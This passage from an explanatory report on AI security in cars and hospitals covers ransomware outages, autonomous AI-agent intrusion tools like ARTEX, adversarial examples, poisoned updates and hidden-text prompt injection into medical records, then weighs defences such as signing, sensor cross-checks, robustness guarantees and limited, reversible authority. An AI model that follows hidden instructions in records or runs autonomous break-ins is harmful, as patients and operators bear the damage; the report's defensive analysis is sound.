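That version also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Attacks may have hastened some deaths by days or weeks, or delayed the discharge of dying patients who would otherwise have died at home. Either would raise deaths in hospital more than deaths overall. The 34% is therefore weaker evidence of lives lost than it appears. But the estimates were higher for the 31 most disruptive attacks, at 1.28 to 1.87 points.

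SecureWorld (2024), reporting on the earlier version, puts the number of Medicare patients killed over the six years at 42 to 67. That is fewer than one per attack, but the total excludes patients with other insurance.

Neighbouring hospitals limited the damage. According to McGlave and colleagues, attacked hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week, and ambulances brought 26% fewer people to their emergency departments. Nearby hospitals took in almost all of the displaced emergency patients, with no detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. This fallback depends on the neighbours' computers still working, so an attack on a supplier they all share could remove it.

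Two attacks in 2024 hit shared suppliers. One, in February, hit Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American hospitals and insurers. Hospitals could still treat patients, but many could not get paid. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that among hospitals that received emergency funding, incoming Medicare revenue fell by an average of 66% over six weeks compared with a year earlier. The funding exceeded the loss for most of them. Hospitals that applied for help had probably lost more than average, so the 66% figure does not describe every American hospital.

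In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. Doctors can examine a patient without a computer, but they cannot measure potassium levels in blood by hand. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation listed a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors.

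Such disruptions are now routine. The National cites a count by the US Health Management Academy of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, slightly more than one a month. Hospitals diverted ambulances or postponed operations, and five of the outages lasted more than a month. Outages also happen without an attack. In November 2026, a fault at Microsoft left hundreds of NHS hospitals and GP surgeries unable to confirm appointments or see patient information.

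### When AI would make an outage worse

These were outages of ordinary computing, and the harm came from missing records, test results and payments. If a hospital uses AI only as an extra check, losing it returns the hospital to the standard of care it had before. Losing AI does more harm if the hospital relies on it in place of people.

Staffing is one way this can happen. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%. Suppose a department with 100 hours of reading a week adopts the system and keeps only enough staff for 56. If the AI fails, the remaining staff fall 44 hours further behind every week. They could keep up by having one radiologist read each mammogram instead of the usual two, but patients would lose the second opinion. A department that had kept all its staff could return to its old routine.

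An AI outage would do more harm if doctors had lost skill while relying on the system. Suppose AI raises a clinic's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 34%. A day without AI would lower detection by 6 percentage points if the doctors had kept their old skill, but by 12 if their unaided rate had slipped to 22%. The clinic might not notice the decline until the outage, because its results with AI would still look good.

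The danger also depends on how long the work can wait. A mammogram can usually wait a few days for a radiologist, but an insulin pump has to deliver a dose within minutes. The danger is also greater if the AI and its substitute can fail for the same reason. Paper charts help little if the only current list of patients' drugs is on the failed network, and a second AI product can't replace the first if both run on the cloud service that failed.

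Hospitals can prepare for outages by practising. Two in the United Arab Emirates told The National that they have written outage procedures, and one holds regular drills. A drill that turns off only the records system would not show whether staff can still do the work that a model normally does for them.

### Records that doctors can always open

Because people are the fallback, hospitals have to make sure staff can reach the information they need. A failed login can keep a doctor from that information just as an attack can. In Help Net Security's *If you can’t patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven explains that hospitals relax some of their security controls for this reason. Ward workstations stay logged in for a whole shift. Many hospitals also have "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record in an emergency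 and leaves the decision about whether it was justified until afterwards.

Banks, by contrast, may require a second proof of identity or make a customer wait before a higher transfer limit takes effect. A delayed payment is usually just a nuisance, but a delay in learning that an unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin can be fatal. Preuveneers adds that people work around controls that get in their way, so a stricter rule can leave a hospital less secure if nurses respond by sharing passwords.

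The relaxed controls also help intruders. Anyone who reaches an unlocked workstation can use it without a password, and the log will record their actions under the name of whoever signed in at the start of the shift. Someone who tricks a busy doctor into revealing a password may also get the doctor's emergency access.

Checking afterwards works better against some intruders than others. Suppose staff use emergency access 500 times a week and auditors have time to examine a random tenth of the cases. An intruder who opens 50 records to steal data in bulk has a 99.5% chance that the auditors will examine at least one of them:

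1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

An intruder who reads or alters one patient's record has a 90% chance of escaping the audit. Even if the auditors pick that record, they may review it only after a doctor has acted on the change.

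## What attackers have done so far

Nearly all the attacks on driving and medical models described so far were experiments. Public records up to early December 2026 do not appear to include a confirmed case of someone harming people by deceiving or poisoning a learned model in a vehicle or in clinical care. Criminals and hostile states attack transport and healthcare constantly, but they use stolen passwords, ransomware and other methods that work against any organisation with computers.

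The nearest thing to an exception on the roads was a 2023 protest in San Francisco, where activists stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The taxis didn't move until someone removed the cones. The activists did use an input to stop the cars, although a car that doesn't drive with an object on its bonnet is arguably working as intended. In medicine, the nearest case is Mindgard's manipulation of Doctronic's chatbot, which was a security test.

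Collections of attacks on AI also draw heavily on research. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) gathers 93 distinct threats to machine learning: 55 from academic papers, 12 from the AI Incident Database, and 26 from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS includes researchers' demonstrations as well as crimes. The 93 are kinds of threat, drawn from every industry, so they do not show how many victims there have been.

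### Ransomware and stolen data

The security company Forescout tracked 461 public ransomware claims against healthcare providers worldwide between January and August 2026, Help Net Security reports. It also tracked 300 claims by hacktivists, hackers with political aims who often try to knock a website offline. Together, these average about 95 claims a month.

The latest full-year count for vehicles comes from Upstream Security, which sells protection for connected vehicles. It found 494 publicly reported incidents in the automotive and "smart mobility" industries in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, according to TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation*. Ransomware accounted for 44% of them, and 68% involved a data breach. These categories overlap because ransomware gangs often copy a victim's files before locking them. Attackers worked remotely in 92% of cases, and the most common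 weak point was the servers supporting the vehicles.

In its report, Upstream also warns about prompt injection and poisoned training data, but TechTime presents these as risks and gives no count of actual cases. Many of the 494 incidents did not involve how a car drives. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its factories, but its cars could still be driven. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* cites the attack as an example of severe and prolonged disruption.

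Like Forescout, Upstream benefits from reporting high numbers, and a rise can also come from better reporting or from monitoring more sources. The two totals are not comparable, because one counts attackers' claims over eight months and the other counts reported incidents over a year. Still, ordinary attacks on hospitals are common, and the outages they cause may already have killed patients.

### Claimed and confirmed attacks

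Ransomware gangs publish the names of their victims to pressure them into paying. A gang can exaggerate what it took, list an old victim again or invent an attack, so some of the 461 claims may be false. The count also misses some attacks, because a hospital that pays quickly may never be listed. Hacktivists' claims are even weaker evidence, because a group may claim to have crippled a hospital when it only took down a public web page for ten minutes.

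Official figures can be ambiguous too. In October 2026, attackers broke into a backup service run by ConnectWise, an American software company, and used it to target the company's customers. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer accounts within a cloud service). But IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says the figure refers to attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised accounts, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Huntress could count only the break-ins it found, so the true number is between 162 and about 2,250.

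Totals also depend on how serious an attack has to be to count. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

People sometimes mistake outages for attacks. Officials attributed most of the November outages at Microsoft and several US agencies to technical problems (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Some outages seem to have happened because organisations were rushing to install patches for flaws that AI had found (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

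### Removing the stop sign

Sceptics explain the lack of attacks on models by saying that attackers take the easiest route. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that much of the field studied an attacker who could only make tiny changes to an image. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. A driverless car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them over.

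*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines phishing pages that got past a commercial detector built on learned image recognition. These pages imitate a real company's website to steal passwords, and the criminals had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. So criminals do evade learned models that stop them from making money, as spammers have done for over 20 years. But they rarely need advanced methods such as computing gradients, the mathematics used to design faint changes to an image.

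Records of ordinary intrusions fit this view. Among large organisations, 88% of the incidents in the NCSC's annual review began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a phishing message, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote-access service. But most large organisations have no model that drives a vehicle or chooses a drug, so their incidents provide little evidence about whether attackers would target one.

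A vandal who wants to cause a crash at one junction has little reason to put misleading stickers on a stop sign when he could knock it down. Stickers make more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Human drivers soon notice and report a missing sign, but they can still read one whose stickers mislead only machines, so that sign might stay up for weeks. Knocking down signs also takes a separate trip to each junction, whereas altered software could reach a whole fleet.

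### Attacks that look like mistakes

A ransomware gang has to reveal its attack to get paid, but someone who alters a scan or a sign has reason to hide it, and the result looks much like an ordinary error. The hospital dosing model described earlier makes about one error a day, or 365 a year, and that total would typically vary by about 19 from year to year by chance alone. If an attacker caused ten more errors, nobody could tell from the total. Staff would have to investigate individual cases using the original inputs, which the attacker may have replaced.

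The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence against secret attacks than against obvious ones. This argument has limits, since someone could use it to justify believing in any number of attacks that never happened. An attack that injured many people or stopped a whole fleet would probably prompt an investigation thorough enough to find the cause.

Attackers also have more reason to target models now. When Gilmer's team wrote, there were few driverless taxis to attack, and now there are thousands. Clinics would gain from altering images if insurers began to base payments on a model's output. The NCSC warns in its review that the use of AI has given attackers more to exploit in hospitals and airports, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

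Some attackers do not need to make money. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports the NCSC's estimate that, in one year, three-quarters of attacks on critical infrastructure (which includes hospitals, water and electricity) could be traced to hostile states. A state might want to stop a city's taxis during a crisis, for example.

Attackers can also reach a model through ordinary intrusion, the way Kaspersky's researchers reached car engines and Mirsky's team altered CT scans. According to the FBI, intruders' AI agents have used exposed cloud credentials to modify systems that distribute iPhone apps. Someone with similar access at a medical software company could send hospitals an altered model.

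An intruder who can already lock a hospital's records may have little reason to use that access to tamper with a diagnostic model. Locking the records is an easy way to demand money, and tampering with the model would take more work for a less certain return.

### Break-ins run by AI agents

Ordinary intrusion became much easier in autumn 2026. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, NCSC, 24 November 2026) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct AI agents to break into computers. Developers built these programs so that organisations could test their own defences.

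The best known of these programs is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX divides it into tasks and gives them to agents, which send commands to the target, read the responses and decide what to try next. It relies on an outside AI model, most often a cheap one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

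The FBI's alert of 13 November lists healthcare among the sectors attacked with ARTEX, but IBTimes UK points out that the alert names no hospital confirmed to have been breached. The security company CrowdStrike has described one attack on an unnamed healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI model for a way in. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs it as a command. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told Johnson that the attacker had not told the agent which services to examine.

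SQL injection is decades old. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found no new weaknesses in other attacks either, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Unlike human intruders, the agents are quick, thorough and cheap to run in large numbers. They also send bursts of requests that monitoring software can detect, although future versions may be stealthier.

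Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the research company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 computers. Some of the users may be legitimate testers, so counts of the tools measure crime no more reliably than counts of claims do.

On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to automated attacks in general. It said that campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure and government around the world since at least October, with AI agents handling every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. Constantin (2026) notes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the notice names no victims. Neither the FBI nor the NCSC reported an attack in which these agents deceived a driving or medical model.

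### What an attacker stands to gain

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth trying if

gain × chance of success > cost + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the punishment would cost the attacker. The table applies this to a small clinic that might pay a $200,000 ransom. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Skilled person working by hand | AI agents | AI agents, attacker safe from arrest |
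|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gain × chance of success | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of an attempt | $5,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Expected penalty | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Average profit | −$4,000 | $950 | $1,950 |
| Lowest chance of success worth trying | 3% | 0.53% | 0.025% |

The clinic's defences are equally good in all three columns. It was safe from the first attacker because it was not worth the trouble of attacking, but it is a target in the other two.

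The cost of mounting an attack has changed the most. Amazon found thieves using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then using the stolen keys to run the agents that hunted for more, so the victims were paying for the attacks, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*. People still have to handle the ransom, and for at least one gang that had become slower than breaking in. An American company that offered to pay was told that the hackers were too busy and would come back when they had capacity, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, which relays a Reuters report.

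It is less clear whether each attempt has become more likely to succeed. CrowdStrike says a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4%. In the ConnectWise case, the 162 compromised accounts reported by Huntress are about 7% of those targeted. There are no comparable figures for the same attacks done by hand, but at $50 an attempt, a 4% success rate is enough to make the attacks worthwhile.

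The expected penalty for each attack has probably fallen, because a gang that attacks 90 organisations instead of nine does not face ten times the prison sentence. Attackers whose own government protects them may not go to prison at all. Attackers who use automation can still be caught, as when South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them using ARTEX.

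The gain from a ransom has not obviously changed. The possible gain from attacking a model has grown as fleets and hospitals rely on models more, but there is no public evidence that anyone has obtained it. AI has mainly made attacks over a network easier, such as altering stored scans, planting text in medical records or tampering with software updates. Physical attacks still require someone to stick a pattern on a road sign or aim a laser from the roadside.

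As long as hospitals pay to unlock their files, locking files will usually be more profitable for attackers than altering scans. That could change if better backups make hospitals less willing to pay. An intruder with access to a hospital's image store could then claim to have altered some of its scans and demand money to identify them. The claim would not have to be true, because a hospital that could not check its images would have to treat all of them as suspect.

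## Engineering defences and their limits

Engineers can reject false data before it reaches a model, make the model harder to fool, or limit the damage when it gives a wrong answer. Each defence has gaps, and an attacker can use some defences against the system they protect.

### Checking where data came from

A hospital can protect its scans with digital signatures. When a scanner saves an image, it calculates a code from the pixels and the patient's details, then signs the code with its own secret key. Changing a single pixel would change the code. The radiologist's workstation recalculates the code and checks the signature with the matching public key. Mirsky's team altered scans on their way to the PACS, but without the scanner's secret key they could not have given them a valid signature.

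Cars can protect messages on the CAN bus in a similar way. The sending and receiving computers share a secret key, and the sender adds a code calculated from the key, the message and a counter. The counter stops an intruder from replaying a recorded braking message. Messages on the original CAN bus hold only eight bytes of data, so the code has to be short. A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million possible values. An intruder making 1,000 guesses a second would need almost five hours on average to find a valid one, and the large number of rejected messages would reveal the attack long before then.

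Most of the cost of signing medical images comes from managing keys and replacing old equipment. Many older scanners can't sign images, and compressing or anonymising a signed image breaks its signature. A hospital that refused every unsigned scan would also turn away patients who bring images on a disc from another clinic. Warning staff about unsigned scans is more practical, though staff who see too many warnings will start to ignore them.

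A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the data is true. A camera will correctly sign its picture of an altered stop sign, and an intruder who controls a scanner's computer can make the scanner sign forged scans.

### Comparing independent sensors

A false reading is easier to notice if another sensor measures the same thing in a different way. Suppose a car's wheel sensors show that it travelled 20 metres in the past second, while its satellite receiver shows 35. The difference is far larger than normal error, so the car can ignore the satellite position for a while. In an interview with Help Net Security, Davy Preuveneers gives similar advice about sensors for people with diabetes. He recommends authenticating the device, then checking that its readings are plausible.

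Sensors never agree exactly, so the car has to tolerate small differences. If it accepts a difference of half a metre a second, an attacker can shift the false position by 0.3 metres a second and put it 3 metres off after ten seconds, which is most of a lane's width. Comparing positions over a longer period would catch this, but wheel sensor errors also accumulate over time, so a longer comparison needs a wider tolerance.

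When two sensors disagree, the car can't determine which is wrong. A third sensor can break the tie, unless the attacker can fool two at once. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that Tesla's driving systems leave out lidar and radar and rely on several cameras. An altered sign may fool every camera that can see it.

Their survey of 237 papers also warns that combining sensors can amplify an attack. If the software brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can trigger the brakes by fooling only the weakest sensor. Like the rule that accepts a sign after one frame, this makes it harder to hide a real object but easier to fake one.

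### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training prepares a model for false data that gets past these checks. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that raises the model's loss the most. It then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered image:

chosen weights = those that minimise the average of the highest loss(model(x + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

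As in the formula for attacking scans, x is the image, y is the correct answer and ε is the most that each pixel can change. The change to the image is δ.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much this lowers accuracy on ordinary images, using 186 models from a public leaderboard. The table covers three of the four tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000.

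| Test | Largest change to a pixel, as a share of the brightness range | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 1.6% | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of exactly the same design, where Bunzel could find one. The averages include models from as early as 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.3% under attack, so under attack it still misclassified about one picture in four, including some it would have got wrong anyway.

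Suppose, using the CIFAR-10 averages, that an ordinary model correctly classifies 95.4% of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training would improve overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than about 13% of all images, and few operators face attacks that often. But if an error caused by an attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, adversarial training would reduce total harm once attackers altered about 0.15% of images.

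The loss of accuracy from adversarial training may be smaller in medicine. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on chest X-rays, CT scans and knee MRI scans. Accuracy fell when there were few training images, but the loss was smaller with about 191,000 X-rays. It largely disappeared when the network had separate internal settings for ordinary and altered images, except for pneumonia, which was present in only 2.4% of the X-rays.

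Using separate settings for ordinary and altered scans is difficult in practice, because a hospital doesn't know whether an incoming scan has been altered. The good accuracy on ordinary scans seems to depend on using the settings meant for them, which may resist attacks less well.

Adversarial training helps a model resist only changes like those it was trained on. A sticker, a forged tumour or a line of text is a much bigger change than the limits in the table allow. The accuracy under attack also reflects only the attacks the testers tried. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that attackers can often generate adversarial examples with less computing than defenders need, and that common measures of robustness poorly predict performance against real attacks.

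### Guarantees against small changes

Some methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build a network with this property by limiting how fast its scores can change as the input changes. If L is that limit, then

guaranteed size = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (L × √2)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Suppose L is 1 and the model scores an image 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "speed limit". No change smaller than 0.7 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.5, can make the model choose a different answer.

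This calculation requires only one run of the model. Formal verification, which treats the network as a set of equations and inequalities to solve, becomes impractical for large networks. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which is hard to do for every camera frame in a moving car. Its guarantee also holds only with a stated probability.

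The guarantees cover only tiny changes. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists results for an earlier network, BRONet, on Tiny-ImageNet, a test of small pictures in 200 categories. BRONet classified 41.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly. It gave correct answers with a guarantee against changes of size 0.14 for 29.0% of all the pictures, and against changes of size 0.42 for 12.1%. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.7. A change of 0.14 spread evenly over a whole picture would alter each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale.

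Brau and colleagues stress that a guaranteed answer is stable but may be wrong. If a model misses a tumour, the guarantee means only that it will still miss the tumour if someone changes the scan slightly.

In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies reported that verification methods were "orders of magnitude behind" the best image-recognition models. They also concluded that existing methods could not give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A clinic therefore can't obtain a proof that its language model will ignore hidden instructions.

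### Noticing unusual inputs

The National Academies recommend giving each learned component a detector that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. The detector compares the network's internal representation of the input with its representations of familiar ones. But a network learns only the features it needs for its task, so it may represent a new object as familiar if the object differs in a feature that never varied during training.

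Engineers can also have a model output a list of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 99% probability. A long list indicates high uncertainty. The 99% holds only if new inputs resemble those the engineers used to calibrate the method, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

How a system responds to an alarm should depend on how often its alarms are false. If a car's camera takes 20 frames a second and the detector wrongly flags one frame in 10,000, the car gets a false alarm about every eight minutes. Passengers might not mind if the car slowed slightly each time, but it would be unusable if it stopped each time.

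The National Academies suggest such a graded response. A car that can't identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which gives its cameras a better view. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed braking. A similar rule might have helped there, because a car can slow down for something in its path without classifying it correctly.

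### A simple controller that can overrule the model

Engineers can also place a much simpler program between the model and the brakes. The model drives as long as the car could still stop in time, and otherwise the simple controller takes over. It uses a formula short enough for engineers to prove what the controller will do:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A car travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph) that takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then slows by 6 metres a second every second needs 4 + 33 = 37 metres to stop. If the controller checks every tenth of a second, the car moves two metres between checks, so the controller has to brake when a stationary obstacle is 39 metres away, whatever the model recommends. A real controller would add a margin in case the model speeds the car up between checks.

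The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. But it assumes the brakes perform as expected and the measured distance is correct. On a wet road the car might slow only half as quickly and would need 71 metres to stop. A controller that always allowed for a wet road would brake unnecessarily on dry ones. An attacker who creates a false obstacle can also make the controller brake hard, so the controller should use a different sensor from the model's.

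The National Academies note that most robotics problems are too complex for provably correct guardrails. Engineers can write a simple rule for braking, but not for merging into traffic or stitching a wound.

### Limited and reversible authority

A hard limit prevents a system from taking certain actions, such as giving more than a set amount of insulin in an hour. The limit has to operate outside the model so that an attacker's wording can't override it. Doctronic says its exclusion of opioids works this way. A developer could enforce such an exclusion by giving the system a pharmacy account without permission to order opioids.

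In an August 2026 review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommend making such limits the default for dangerous or irreversible actions. They argue that AI's authority should be "limited, observable, reversible". The table applies their main proposals to a clinic.

| Measure | Use in a clinic | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The model summarises records but can't edit them | A false summary misleads a doctor |
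| Approval gate | A doctor approves each prescription | The doctor approves without checking |
| Staged authority | The model starts with a few low-risk drugs | Good results don't carry over to riskier drugs |
| Separating advice from action | The model proposes an order, and a program with fixed rules sends it | The rules rely on a false record |
| Rollback | Staff restore yesterday's drug lists | A patient has already taken the wrong dose |

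The review also proposes judging a defence by how long a fault lasts before someone contains it. A monitor that detects a fault in ten seconds achieves little if staff need two hours to find someone authorised to switch the system off. Limiting how fast the system can act reduces the damage in the meantime. If a program can renew no more than 50 prescriptions an hour, a two-hour fault affects at most 100 patients.

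These recommendations are sensible precautions, but the review does not measure how much harm they prevent. It draws on published work rather than hospital trials, and states that there is little evidence about how AI failures spread between systems. Limits also take up staff time, which the operator often bought the AI to save.

### Where stopping is safe

A system needs a fallback in case its other defences fail. When a lift loses power, springs clamp its brakes shut. The passengers may have to wait an hour for help, but they are rarely in danger, so designers can have the lift stop in response to almost any fault.

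Stopping is safe in a parking space but can cause a crash on an elevated highway, where some cars stopped in Wuhan. Designers therefore need several minimal risk conditions in order of preference. The car might try to leave the highway, then to reach the roadside, and stop in its lane only if it can do neither. The better options require more of the car to be working. To reach the roadside, it has to detect its surroundings, steer and estimate its rough position, perhaps for half a minute. Backup power and a few separate sensors would let it do this after an attack on the main system, but they add to the car's price.

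A patient who depends on a ventilator may die within minutes if it stops, so the machine needs to keep delivering breaths at a preset rate while an alarm alerts staff, who should have a hand-operated breathing bag nearby. When an insulin system's glucose readings appear unreliable, it can return to a background rate chosen by a doctor. This is safer than following false readings or stopping altogether, although a fixed rate can't adjust to a meal or exercise.

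An attacker may also trigger a fallback on purpose, so designers should plan for a whole fleet stopping at once.

### Three checks and one false record

Using several defences helps most if they fail independently. Suppose a clinic uses three checks to catch dangerous prescriptions, and each misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

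But if the three checks are a language model, a rule-based program and a pharmacist, and all three read the same falsified allergy list, they may miss the same cases, so 10% would still get through. If none of them verifies the list, they miss every prescription that the false entry makes look safe.

Even occasional dependence does a lot of damage. If the three checks fail together in 20% of attacks and independently in the rest, the share missed is

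0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

That is about 20 times the rate for independent checks, and nearly all of it comes from the shared record. An attacker who knows how the clinic works would always target that record.

Extra checks raise more false alarms. If three checks each independently flag 2% of safe prescriptions, together they flag almost 6%. A clinic gains more from a check that uses different evidence, such as a phone call to the patient or the pharmacy's history, than from another program that reads the same record.

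### A threat analysis for a prescription-renewal agent

Safety engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each event is, add controls, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a clinic plans to use an AI agent to handle 100,000 prescription renewal requests a year. In the first design, the agent reads patients' messages and records, then sends renewals straight to a pharmacy.

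The assets to protect are patients' health, their private data, the clinic's authority to prescribe and a steady supply of medicine. The example covers only serious injuries, so the clinic would need a separate analysis of privacy. All the figures are illustrative.

| Threat | Entry point | Events a year | Serious injuries per event | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient leaves out a new condition | Patient's message | 200 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
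| Hidden text removes an allergy from the record | Letter from another clinic | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Intruder changes a drug list | Stolen staff password | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Malicious update approves unsafe renewals | Software supplier | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Outage leaves patients without medicine | Cloud service | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 3.5 |

A malicious update is by far the least likely event, expected once a century, but it could injure 50 people. The clinic then chooses a control for each threat and estimates the remaining risk.

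| Threat | Control | Serious injuries a year with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Patient leaves out a new condition | Fixed questions at every renewal, compared with laboratory and pharmacy records; a doctor reviews any change | 0.5 |
| Hidden text removes an allergy | The agent can read letters but can't edit the allergy list | 0.05 |
| Intruder changes a drug list | A second proof of identity, and a call to the patient before a dose changes | 0.1 |
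| Malicious update | A trial on 1% of requests, an hourly cap and rollback | 0.02 |
| Outage | Pharmacists supply a few days' medicine from their own records | 0.02 |
| Total | | 0.69 |

The controls remove about 80% of the risk. Almost three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from patients who leave out information, often unintentionally. More network security would hardly reduce that risk, but having a doctor call patients who take the riskiest drugs might.

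The controls also add to doctors' workload and make some patients wait longer for their medicine. If the questions send 5% of requests to a doctor, the doctors have to review 5,000 a year, or about 20 every working day.

The estimates are also uncertain. If a malicious update is expected once a decade instead of once a century, it becomes the largest threat before controls, at five injuries a year. With controls it adds 0.2 a year, which raises the remaining total to 0.87. The update controls are therefore worth having even though nobody can estimate the likelihood well. The clinic can test some of its other assumptions before launch, for example by sending the agent letters with hidden text.

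The analysis can't settle whether 0.69 serious injuries a year is acceptable. The National Academies call tolerable risk a social judgement that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to make together. If doctors who renew prescriptions by hand cause one serious injury per 100,000 renewals, the agent does slightly better on average but adds a small chance of injuring many people at once. The clinic would have to repeat the analysis whenever it changed the model, added drugs or removed a doctor's approval, which the Utah pilot still requires in its first phase.

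### Devices that nobody can patch

Some of these controls depend on updating software, but a hospital may be unable to update a medical device without recertifying it. Preuveneers recommends changing everything around the device instead, as factories have long done with old industrial machines. The hospital puts the device in its own network zone and allows only the connections it needs. An old CT scanner, for example, might need only to receive the day's patient list and send images to the hospital's image archive (PACS).

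The manufacturer gets remote access only when needed and for a limited time, and the hospital records every session. Staff can block the device's USB ports and restrict its screen to one application. Monitoring software should listen to the device's traffic without sending it anything, because active scans can crash fragile equipment.

Old devices may behave oddly, but they are easier to monitor than office computers in one respect, because they usually contact the same few machines in the same way every day. A detector can learn what is normal for each device and flag anything new for a person to review. Some alerts would come from planned maintenance, such as a software update at three in the morning. The detector learns from the reviewer's decisions, so a reviewer who wrongly accepts an intruder's traffic teaches it to accept more of that traffic.

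Isolation does not protect the connections that remain, such as the link to the PACS that Mirsky's team tapped. A hospital can encrypt that link by installing a small device at each end, without changing the scanner's software. But an intruder who controls the PACS could still attack the scanner through the permitted connection.

### Machine learning and safety engineering

The National Academies' report concludes that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and that making learned systems safe requires a new discipline that draws on both. Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on its own and report its average accuracy. Safety engineers study the whole system, write down what each part must do, and trace how its failure could hurt someone. A learned model doesn't fit easily into this process because it has no written specification,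 only the examples it was trained on.

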